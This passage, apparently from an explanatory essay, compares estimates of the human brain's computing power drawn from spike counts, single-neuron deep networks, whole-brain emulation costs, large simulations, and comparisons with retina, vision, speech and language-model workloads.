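| Kurzweil, 2005, upper bound | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
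| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 | about 50 | 6 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^15 |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 | 10^14 |

Some of the published totals are loosely rounded. Mead also seems to have made a mistake, since his inputs multiply to 10^17 rather than the 10^16 he gave. Bostrom's five operations are five bits of information per signal.

Five of the seven estimates use between one and five operations per spike. Their published totals differ by a factor of 100, but would differ by a factor of only five if they all assumed the same number of spikes. Most of the difference therefore comes from their assumptions about how many synapses there are and how often neurons fire. If Lennie is right about energy, the firing rates of 100 and 200 are impossible as averages, and even 10 is too high.

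The other two estimates stay higher because they include more computation per spike. Sarpeshkar included the voltage curve, learning and firing decisions, and presented his figure as a lower bound. Kurzweil's upper bound includes 1,000 calculations per spike for interactions between inputs in the dendrites, and he meant it to cover a simulation detailed enough to reproduce an individual's personality.

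At the other extreme, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated only about 10^12 in 1996. He assumed 10^13 synapses, counted each spike as one bit, and divided by 64 because supercomputers worked with 64-bit numbers.

Several of these estimates are within a factor of ten of one another, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because they all come from the same method. If counting spikes is the wrong way to measure the brain, all of them are wrong.

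The estimate depends heavily on the assumed firing rate. In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, a preprint about their model of neurons arranged on spheres, Ma and Guo (2025) estimate the brain at 86 petaflops to 1.72 exaflops. They multiply 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike, roughly one for each synapse that feeds into the neuron, and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. They get that rate from the refractory period, the half a millisecond to a millisecond after a spike in which a neuron cannot fire again. The calculation therefore assumes that every neuron in the brain constantly fires at the highest conceivable rate.

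Even in Ma and Guo's simulations, the neurons in a network with every possible connection fired only about 340 times per second. Ma and Guo also cite Lennie's paper for the share of the brain's power used for computing, but don't apply its limit on firing rates. At firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, their calculation gives 8.6 × 10^12 to 8.6 × 10^14 operations per second, almost exactly the range that Carlsmith gets with one FLOP per spike.

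The preprint also derives the figure of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s that appears in Ma and Guo's later paper. They base it on the brain's storage capacity, which they calculate by assuming that neurons can distinguish times as short as the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds. A spike lasts about a millisecond, and nothing known about neurons suggests timing remotely that fine.

### A deep network for a single neuron

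The best evidence for a much higher figure is that dendrites can do more than carry inputs to the cell body to be added up, which is all they do in the simple models. Inputs that arrive close together can strengthen or weaken each other, and dendrites can produce their own spikes. In one set of recordings from living animals, there were five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell body.

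In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues measured this complexity by testing how large an artificial neural network has to be to imitate one neuron. They fed random inputs into the synapses of a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal cell from the cortex, and trained networks to predict the cell's voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. According to Carlsmith, they needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

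Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. An NMDA receptor lets current through only if the voltage around it is already raised, so the effect of one input depends on what nearby inputs are doing. Without these receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate the simulated cell.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation it would take to run the large network for every neuron in a brain. The first layer takes in 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps and feeds 128 channels, which requires 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiplications. Each of the other six layers needs 128 × 35 × 128, for a combined 3.4 million. Each multiplication is paired with an addition, so the network does about 18 million FLOP for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s. With 10^11 neurons the total is 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which he rounds to 2 ×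 10^21. The lead author told him that his figure for the network's computation looked about right.

That is 20,000 times the top of his main range, and close to the upper bound derived separately from the brain's energy supply. The estimate also assumes that every neuron is as complicated as a large pyramidal cell. If only the 16 billion neurons in the cortex needed such a network, the total would be about 3 × 10^20.

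A network trained to imitate something need not do so with the least computation possible, which is the objection to using either number. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, expect that a smaller one could do the job, and have released their data so that others can look for it. They also required the network to match individual spikes and the exact voltage, and nobody knows whether the brain's work depends on such detail. Finally, the network imitated a simulated cell, which may be more or less complicated than a real one.

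Earlier work suggests that much smaller models can be nearly as accurate. In 2003 Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to explain 94% of the variation in another simulated pyramidal cell, and a one-layer network to explain 82%. The cells and inputs were different, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that fewer than seven layers may be enough.

Dario Amodei, who advised on Carlsmith's project and now runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a more general reason to expect dendrites to add only modestly to the computation. Dendrites branch like a tree, and much of what they do is add up groups of inputs and pass each sum through a simple function. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes 1 FLOP and the function takes 10. A neuron without dendrites then needs 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own function, raises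 this to 1,120. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so even the most elaborate dendrites would multiply the total by only about 11.

This argument compares the branches with a neuron that processes all 1,000 inputs at every step, but Carlsmith's estimate for synapses counts only inputs that receive a spike. If each input receives one spike per second, that is on average one input per millisecond. If the computer has to recalculate a hundred branches every millisecond whether or not they receive spikes, the dendrites could require hundreds of times as much computation as the synapses. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions require.

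Beniaguev and colleagues proposed settling part of the question by trying to teach a real pyramidal neuron to recognise handwritten digits, which a seven-layer network can do. If one cell could learn this, it would be strong evidence against simple models of neurons. Christiano was very sceptical that it could. Needing a powerful network to predict a neuron doesn't make the neuron equally powerful, just as a hurricane can't do everything that the supercomputer forecasting it can.

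### Whether a graphics card could do it

All the lower estimates count operations only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith calls this the sparse FLOPs assumption. If a computer instead updated each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond, it would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOPs per second, even if each update took only one FLOP.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts the assumption and narrows the count to between 10^13 and 10^14 spikes through synapses per second. He regards 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound on what human-level AI would need. A single graphics card comes close to that bound. Ma and Guo list NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090, sold mainly to gamers, at 82.5 teraflops, or about 0.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

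Critics reply that the card can't get close to that speed on this kind of work, because graphics processors are fastest when multiplying dense matrices and the brain's activity is sparse. If neurons fire once a second on average, only one in a thousand fires in any millisecond, so almost all the operations in a dense multiplication would be multiplications by zero.

The connections are sparse too. One critic estimates that neurons in the cortex make at most a tenth of the connections they could make locally, so a dense grid for 10^14 synapses would need about 10^15 entries, most of them zero. Updating the grid 100 times per second would take 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. A factor of ten comes from the missing connections, and a factor of a hundred comes from updating synapses that have received no signal.

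A program could skip the zeros, but memory would then limit its speed, as it limited Summit's on HPCG. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 spikes per second require 10^14 bytes per second, and the card can fetch only about 10^12. The job would take around 100 cards, with their arithmetic circuits idle most of the time. Summit's GPUs could together fetch 2.5 × 10^16 bytes per second, which is easily enough, but the synapses would also have to fit in Summit's memory and its network would have to deliver the spikes in time.

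Carlsmith's figures already assume fast enough memory. He regards the wasted multiplications as an engineering problem, and some chip designers are trying to avoid them. On that view, 10^14 can be right as the number of useful operations and 10^17 as the rated speed a dense processor would need to perform them.

Byrnes's main answer is that a program doesn't need to copy the brain synapse by synapse. For instance, the cortex may represent an idea by activating a small random set of neurons from a huge pool, while a program could give the idea a serial number. He may be right, and such a program might need far less than 10^14 FLOP/s, but counting synapses can't show this. The count measures how much computation it would take to copy the brain's signals. Estimating the computation needed by a program that works differently requires other evidence, such as the performance of AI systems on tasks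 that brains also do.

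## Estimating the brain from the cost of simulating it

Simulating a brain usually takes more computing power than a count of its spikes suggests. A simulation usually advances in small time steps, and at each step the computer may recalculate every neuron or synapse, whether or not anything has happened there. The computing power needed depends far more on how much biological detail the simulation includes, with estimates ranging from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of the brain to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that tracks individual molecules.

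### The cost of time steps

Updating 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s at one FLOP per update. Nearly all of these updates happen when no spike has arrived. Ten FLOP per update would raise the total to 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s, and also shortening the time step to a tenth of a millisecond, which is common in brain simulation, would raise it to 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

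The updates between spikes track the gradual rise and fall of the current after each spike, and changes in the synapse's strength that can last for seconds after heavy use. But in some models, a program can wait for the next spike and then calculate exactly what has changed since the last one.

A program can therefore update its neurons at every step and its synapses only when spikes arrive. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gives the cost of this mixed method:

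operations per second = (cost of updating a neuron × neurons ÷ length of step) + (cost of delivering a spike × firing rate × neurons × synapses per neuron)

A simulation of 10^11 neurons, with steps of a tenth of a millisecond, one spike per second and 10,000 synapses per neuron, requires 10^15 neuron updates and 10^15 spike deliveries per second. The least computationally demanding neuron model in the roadmap takes about 5 FLOP per update. If a delivery takes one FLOP, the total is 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Updating each of the 10^15 synapses at every step would raise the total to 10^20 FLOP/s, with nearly all of the increase coming from the synapses. Updating neurons only when they receive spikes would save little, because a neuron with 10,000 inputs that each fire once a second receives a spike every tenth of a millisecond on average.

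### From groups of neurons to single molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom asked what it would take to emulate a brain, which means reproducing its internal workings closely enough that the copy behaves like the original for the same reasons. They mainly had in mind a copy that would keep most of one person's memories and skills. This goal is stricter than Carlsmith's, which was only to do the brain's tasks.

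Their table of processing demands has a row for each level of detail, and each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| Level of detail | What the computer updates | FLOP per update | Updates per second | Printed total, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, average activity | 10^13 connections | 1 | 100 | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology (ion channels, voltages, currents) | 10^15 compartments | 1,000 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
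| Metabolome (concentrations of small molecules) | 10^18 quantities | 1,000 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| Proteome (concentrations of proteins) | 10^19 quantities | 1,000 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 quantities | 1,000 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^21 quantities | 1,000 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The factors in the row for spiking networks multiply to 10^19, ten times the printed total, so the row contains a mistake or at least leaves out a step. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* repeats the printed total.

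The electrophysiology figure is also doubtful. The roadmap assumes 1,000 FLOP per compartment per millisecond, which comes to 10^21 FLOP/s, but its printed total of 10^22 FLOP/s requires 1,000 FLOP every tenth of a millisecond. An appendix estimates much the same model at only 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, by multiplying 10^15 compartments by 1,200 FLOP. But the Hodgkin–Huxley model takes 1,200 FLOP to simulate one millisecond, so simulating all the compartments for a second would take 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The roadmap's own inputs therefore support about 10^21 FLOP/s, which makes the printed total ten times too high and the appendix's estimate a thousand times too low.

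Even the thousandfold error is small compared with the table's range of 28 orders of magnitude. The figure in the bottom row is only about seven orders of magnitude below Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter.

Choosing a row means deciding which details can be left out. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation, meaning that above some size or timescale its behaviour no longer depends on the fine details below. Computers have it, so a program can imitate an old computer exactly by reproducing its bits, without modelling the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies affect large ones. There is some reason to doubt that the brain has it, since stimulating a single neuron has changed an animal's decision about what it sensed. Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no scale separation at any level.

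In an informal poll they took at a workshop on the subject, the consensus was that emulation would need a level of detail between a spiking network and the metabolome, for which the printed table gives 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might have to include protein complexes, though later ones could drop most of that detail once researchers had learned what mattered. John Fiala, who proposed the levels, thought that capturing what is particular to one person's brain would take at least a spiking network, and that the chemistry inside neurons probably mattered too.

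The poll is weak evidence about the brain because it was small, its participants were people interested in emulation, and their answers ranged over seven orders of magnitude. The answers are also probably too high for Carlsmith's question, because the participants were judging what it would take to copy a brain. A machine that only had to write code or review papers as well as a person could ignore whatever makes one brain different from another.

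### A recount in 2025

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) limited their estimates to two models. Following a 2014 paper by Skocik and Long, they counted the arithmetic operations in the equations for one neuron and one synapse, then scaled up to whole brains. The simpler model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up incoming current, gradually lose charge and fire when their voltage reaches a threshold. Its synapses produce a current that rises and fades after each spike. The more complex model divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley ion channels, and its synapses also weaken or strengthen with recent use.

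The web summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that simulating a mouse brain would need about 5 to 10 petaflops and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. Simulating a human brain would need about 10 exaflops (10^19 FLOP/s) and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Both estimates assume 16-bit arithmetic.

That human figure matches the roadmap's for a spiking network once the multiplication is corrected, though partly by luck. The roadmap used 10^15 synapses and 1,000 steps per second. At the 10,000 steps per second that Zanichelli and colleagues treat as typical, 10^19 FLOP/s allows ten operations per update on only 10^14 synapses.

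The choice of neuron model hardly affects a total of 10^19 FLOP/s. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes at most about 40 FLOP per millisecond, so 86 billion of them need 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Neurons with five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, each taking 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, need about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Both are small fractions of the total, so the synapses must account for the rest. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that researchers have published far less about how much computation synapse models need than about neuron models. They also estimate that updating synapses only when spikes arrive would reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude, which would bring the figure for the human brain down to the upper part of Carlsmith's range.

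An emulation could also need more computation than estimated. Neither model includes long-term changes in synapses, so a brain simulated this way could not form new memories. Both leave out non-neuronal cells and the chemicals that act on whole groups of neurons. A detailed neuron might need hundreds of compartments. The estimate also excludes the computation needed to find the right settings for the neurons and synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic at present to simulate even one neuron molecule by molecule. Such simulations typically cover less than a millionth of a second, while an ion channel can take milliseconds to open.

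Memory is a more immediate problem than arithmetic. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that the simplest useful model would take about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human, and that the GPUs would spend most of their time moving data. The supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, which is enough for the human model. But memory has grown much more slowly than speed. In 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory and ran at 41 teraflops. El Capitan is about 42,000 times as fast but has only 540 times as much memory. The links between chips have improved even more slowly.

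Some of the published memory figures are wrong as well. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the roadmap for an upper figure of 1.12 × 10^28 bits, which no computer could approach. The roadmap's inputs are 10^15 compartments of 14 bytes each, which multiply to 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14 petabytes. The published figure therefore seems to include the factor of 10^11 neurons twice.

### Simulations that have run

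Researchers have been running large networks of simulated neurons for two decades. The runs in the table come from the roadmap, Schons, and *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a platform for simulating the human brain. The slowdown is the number of seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of brain activity.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
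| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11 | 10^15 | 27 processors | 4.2 million |
| Patch of cortex, 2006 | 22 million, six compartments each | 11 billion | Blue Gene, 11.5 teraflops | 5,942 |
| Mouse-scale cortex, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | Blue Gene, 4,096 processors | 10 |
| Cat-scale cortex | 1.6 billion | 887 billion | 147,456 processors | 643 for each spike per second |
| K computer network | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 |
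| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 120 |

The slowdowns don't form a trend, because researchers pick a network that fits the machine they have and run it for as long as their computing time allows. The cat-scale run's slowdown increased with the average firing rate of its neurons, and would have been over 3,000 at 5 spikes per second.

Multiplying a machine's speed by its slowdown gives roughly the speed needed to run the simulation in real time. Izhikevich's 27 processors each ran at 3 billion clock cycles per second. If each did one operation per cycle, simulating one second of brain activity took about 3.5 × 10^17 operations, not far below the roadmap's figure for a spiking network. The 2006 model, with several compartments per neuron, would have needed 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s to run in real time. Scaled up from 11 billion synapses to 10^14 or 10^15, this becomes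 6 × 10^20 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a range that includes the 10^21 FLOP/s implied by the roadmap's inputs for electrophysiology. These figures use the machines' rated speeds, so they count capacity that was idle while waiting for data.

Izhikevich could run a network the size of the human brain on so few processors because he didn't store its synapses. According to Carlsmith, storing the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so the program regenerated the connections at every time step. This works only if the connections are random and never change. Sandberg and Bostrom considered the method badly suited to emulation because a real brain's connections hold what it has learned.

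The largest recent run used LineShine, the machine at the top of the TOP500 list. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of its nodes. The model needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit. Their software can also regenerate synapses instead of storing them, which cut memory use to 22% of the original in a smaller test.

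The program ran at 24.44 petaflops, about 1% of the peak speed of the nodes it used and close to LineShine's HPCG score of 22 petaflops. Both speeds are low for similar reasons. Delivering a spike takes very little arithmetic for each number fetched from memory. The nodes also exchange messages averaging 357 bytes, whereas network links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues reduced the network problem by bundling messages and sending them during the time a signal would take to travel along an axon.

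The simulation ran at 24.44 petaflops for about 2,900 seconds, or roughly 7 × 10^19 FLOP in total. That speed is not an estimate of the brain's requirement, which depends on how much brain time the simulation covered, and the preprint's text doesn't state this. Running the model in real time would take 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s if the simulation covered one second of brain time, or 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s if it covered 100 seconds.

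A 2025 simulation of a mouse's cortex shows how much more computation detailed neuron models can require. It simulated 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at an estimated 7.31 petaflops. The neurons were biophysical models, far more detailed than LineShine's. Fugaku did nearly 3,000 times as many operations per second for each neuron as LineShine, though this figure doesn't adjust for the simulations' different slowdowns.

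### Networks without a brain's wiring

These runs show that existing machines can hold and run a network with as many neurons as a human brain and a number of synapses at the low end of the estimates. They provide much less evidence about whether that network would do what a brain does, because nobody knows how to wire it. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped synapse by synapse is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole.

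The Fudan researchers inferred their network's wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, which Schons says is five to ten times too few. They simulated about five minutes of brain time, which took about ten hours.

Feng and colleagues also started from brain scans. They divided the cortex into 18,432 blocks and the rest of the brain into 1,536, or about 870,000 neurons per block in the cortex and 45 million per block elsewhere. The scans determined how likely neurons in one block were to connect to those in another, and the program drew the strength of each synapse at random. The synapses never changed, because biologists don't yet know enough about learning to set the rules for a whole brain. The researchers plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons under normal and epileptic conditions, and the patterns looked plausibly different. They acknowledged an "apparent mismatch"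 between the output of such simulations and the signals that brain scanners record.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. Even for the worm *C. elegans*, the best recordings capture the activity of only about half the neurons, and fewer when the worm is free to move. Without more complete recordings, modellers can't tell how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs.

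With better data, researchers can achieve a lot with little computing power. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a model of the fruit fly's brain that used the wiring of its 140,000 neurons. When the researchers sent simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced aspects of feeding and grooming. A network of that size runs on a gaming computer. The model is still far from a working fly, since the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model can't fly or learn.

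## Estimating the brain from tasks that machines already do

A program can do part of the brain's work without copying any neurons. Anyone who knows how fast the program runs, and what share of the brain does the same work, can scale up to the whole brain:

operations per second for the brain = operations per second for the program ÷ share of the brain that does the same work

The functional method, as Carlsmith calls it, estimates the brain's computing power from a program that does a task the brain also does. The program's speed is easy to measure, but the share of the brain used for the task is much harder to estimate, and it is often unclear whether the program and the brain are doing the same work.

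### Moravec's retina

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared robot vision programs with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina is part of the brain, and neuroscientists understand it better than almost any other neural circuit. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through layers of other neurons to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell covers one patch of the image and signals differences in brightness across the patch or over time. Moravec therefore treated these cells as detectors of edges and motion.

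A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, according to Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. He assumed that the retina processes ten images per second:

10^6 ganglion cells × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

He put the brain's volume, 1,500 cubic centimetres, at about 100,000 times the retina's. Multiplying the retina's estimated instruction rate by 100,000 gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

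This allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec conceded was probably too few to simulate one. He was assuming efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. In *Ripples and Puddles* he accepts that representing every neuron would take more computation, "maybe a lot". His figure is therefore compatible with the much higher estimates for simulating a brain.

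### Whether the retina does more

Ten images per second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames. But Moravec acknowledged that people can detect flicker up to about 50 flashes per second, and using that rate would raise his total to 5 × 10^14. He based the figure of 100 instructions on his own experience with robots. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected that figure to be accurate.

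The bigger problem is that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash doesn't appear, adapts to changes in lighting, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another.

A network that accurately predicted the ganglion cells' spikes in all conditions would cover these functions. Carlsmith examined two attempts to build one. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on recordings from salamanders. Its predictions correlated with the cells' responses at more than 0.7, close to the limit of about 0.8 set by inconsistency in the responses themselves. In 2017 Batty and colleagues built a network that captured about 80% of the explainable variation in the responses of primate cells.

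The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one second of a cell's output. The first layer accounts for most of this, and many cells could share it. The whole retina needs 10^13 FLOP/s if 2,500 cells share that layer (about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell), but 2 × 10^15 if only ten do, as in a typical experiment. Carlsmith uses 2,500 but says he has no clear way to choose. For the primate network he assumes a separate copy for every cell, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

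Even the lowest of these figures is 10,000 times Moravec's. Some of the gap exists because predicting exact spikes is harder than finding edges. Carlsmith would be surprised if the functions Moravec left out explained all the rest, and a comparison with ordinary vision software supports him. EfficientNet-B2, a network that labels photographs, needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images per second. That is half as much as the salamander network needs, even though such networks typically work on colour images of at least 224 × 224 pixels and the salamander network works on black-and-white patches of 50 × 50. So the spike-predicting networks are probably much larger than the retina's job requires.

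### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons and estimated the brain at 10^13 operations per second. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

His case for volume was that the brain could use several small neurons in place of a large one with the same energy and materials, so the number of neurons means little. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the roadmap for brain emulation, replied that retinal and brain tissue are too different for their volumes to be comparable, and preferred to count neurons. But the ratio of neurons in the brain to neurons in the retina depends on which retinal cells are counted. It is about 1,000 if the light-sensitive cells are included, which gives the retina about 100 million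 neurons, but may be closer to 10,000 without them.

Even the retina's size is uncertain. Moravec describes it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which gives a volume of at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. Sarpeshkar's figures imply 0.4 cubic centimetres. The brain would then be only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's estimate for the brain would fall from 10^14 to 4 × 10^12.

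The table shows Carlsmith's estimates of the whole brain's operations per second for each combination of scaling method and retina estimate.

| Scaled by | Brain ÷ retina | Moravec's 10^9 | Salamander network's 10^13 | Primate network's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
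| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

Moravec's result can therefore change by a factor of 1,000 depending on the scaling, and replacing his retina figure with one from a neural network changes it by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000.

All of these totals assume that the retina is typical of the brain. It probably changes less with experience than the cortex does, and it has fewer connections and less feedback. It also has to be thin and transparent, because light passes through its other layers before reaching the light-sensitive cells. The extra connections and learning elsewhere in the brain might require more computation per gram. Moravec argued the opposite, that vision is so important to survival that evolution has probably packed more computation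 into the retina than into average brain tissue. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that it is not particularly simple compared with other circuits. Programs that match other parts of the brain are a better test of the assumption than further argument.

### Hearing, movement and sight

In 2005 Ray Kurzweil made a similar estimate from hearing. He estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes about 10^11 calculations per second, and that about 0.1% of the brain's neurons do this. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^14 calculations per second.

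He made another estimate from the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Simulating 10,000 of its neurons took about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron. At that rate, the whole brain, with 10^11 neurons, would need 10^15 calculations per second.

The cerebellum is a poor sample for scaling by neuron count. Carlsmith notes that it has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only 10% of its mass, and that most of its neurons seem to have few synapses. At Kurzweil's 10^4 calculations per second per neuron, the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons would need 7 × 10^14 calculations per second. Scaling that up by mass gives 7 × 10^15 for the whole brain, seven times Kurzweil's figure.

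Image classification is a more demanding task that allows a comparison with the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. Image classifiers can sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people can. Units in their early layers respond to edges at particular angles, as do neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the visual cortex to receive those signals. In monkeys, a model based on one such classifier explained 51.6% of the explainable variation in these neurons' spikes, slightly more than a network trained on the neural recordings.

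Yet Carlsmith gives estimates from the visual cortex less weight than those from counting spikes, mainly because nobody knows how much of the visual cortex does anything like classifying images. In the monkey study, the researchers recorded 307 neurons and discarded nearly half because the images explained less than 15% of the variation in their activity. In mice, neurons that respond to images also respond to the animal's own movements. The visual cortex can also fill in missing parts of a moving pattern, and it keeps learning, whereas a typical classifier's weights stay fixed after training. Kate Storrs, another expert he consulted, said that human vision does far more than put a name to whatever a picture mainly shows.

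Classifiers may also be worse than people at labeling images. A network can mislabel an image after tiny changes chosen to cause an error, and it can also mislabel some unaltered photographs.

Carlsmith still treats the comparison with the visual cortex as weak evidence that 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough for the brain. Classifying ten images per second takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. The brain would need 10^17 FLOP/s only if the classifier did the work of a ten-millionth of the brain, or about 8,600 neurons. If it did the work of a thousandth of the brain, the brain would need 10^13 FLOP/s.

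The deep network that imitates a single pyramidal cell takes 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run, nearly twice what EfficientNet-B2 needs to label ten photographs a second. Either most of that arithmetic is unnecessary for the neuron's function, or one neuron does more computation than labelling those photographs requires.

### Drexler's petaflops machine

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, extended the comparison to speech and language in 2019. He started from a computer running at one petaflops, or 10^15 FLOP/s. NVIDIA had sold a machine close to that speed for $150,000 in 2017. Its 960 teraflops equals the tensor-core speed of eight of Summit's GPUs, so Drexler's petaflops refers to low-precision arithmetic.

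For each task, Drexler worked out what share of the computer a program needs to keep up with a person. He then guessed what share of the brain's activity goes into the same narrow task. Dividing the brain's share by the computer's share gives the computer's capacity relative to the brain's.

For images, he noted that the visual cortex makes up more than 10% of the brain and supposed that 1% of it would be enough to do what a classifier does. For speech, he took a tenth of the areas that handle sound and word meaning, which he put at 1% of the brain. He assigned 1% of the brain's activity to translation, but only to cover vocabulary, grammar and idiom, not deeper understanding.

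| Task | Program's speed, FLOP/s | Share of the computer | Share of the brain | Computer ÷ brain | Implied brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ten images per second | 10^10 | 10^-5 | 10^-3 | 100 | 10^13 |
| Transcribing speech as it is spoken | 10^9 | 10^-6 | 10^-3 | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Translating one sentence per second | 10^11 | 10^-4 | 10^-2 | 100 | 10^13 |

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second would make a petaflops machine ten times as powerful as a brain. Drexler concluded that such a machine probably equals or exceeds the brain in "raw computation capacity". AI Impacts quotes a stronger claim from his summary, that petaflops machines "exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain".

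Drexler's figures for the share of the brain that each task uses are guesses, and he invites readers to substitute their own. His conclusion can hold even if they are far off. For the brain to need more than a petaflops, classifying images would have to use less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain, the equivalent of 860,000 neurons. The limit would be 86,000 neurons for transcribing speech and 8.6 million for translation. These numbers seem very small for tasks that people take years to learn.

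One person guessed all the shares, so the agreement between the tasks is less impressive than it looks. Drexler could also use only tasks that machines already did in 2019, so his estimate would miss any other brain work that needs far more computation. His figures also leave out the formation of long-term memories. They are good evidence that a petaflops is plenty for seeing, hearing and translating at the level of those programs, but weaker evidence about the brain's other work.

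### A language model at 100 tokens per second

Current language models write code, answer questions and analyse documents, so they cover much more of the brain's work than Drexler's programs did. The French company Mistral AI has published the size of one such model, Mistral Large 4. It has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training, of which 52 billion are active at a time (Mistral, 2026).

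The model uses only a fraction of its parameters to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. It consists partly of 128 smaller networks called experts, and for each token it uses four of them plus one that is always active, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

The arithmetic follows from what a parameter does. Nearly all of them are weights, and to produce a token the computer multiplies each active weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per active parameter:

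2 × 52 billion = 1.04 × 10^11 FLOP per token

At 100 tokens per second, the model therefore needs about 10^13 FLOP/s. The rule leaves out training and the work of comparing each new token with earlier ones, which takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer.

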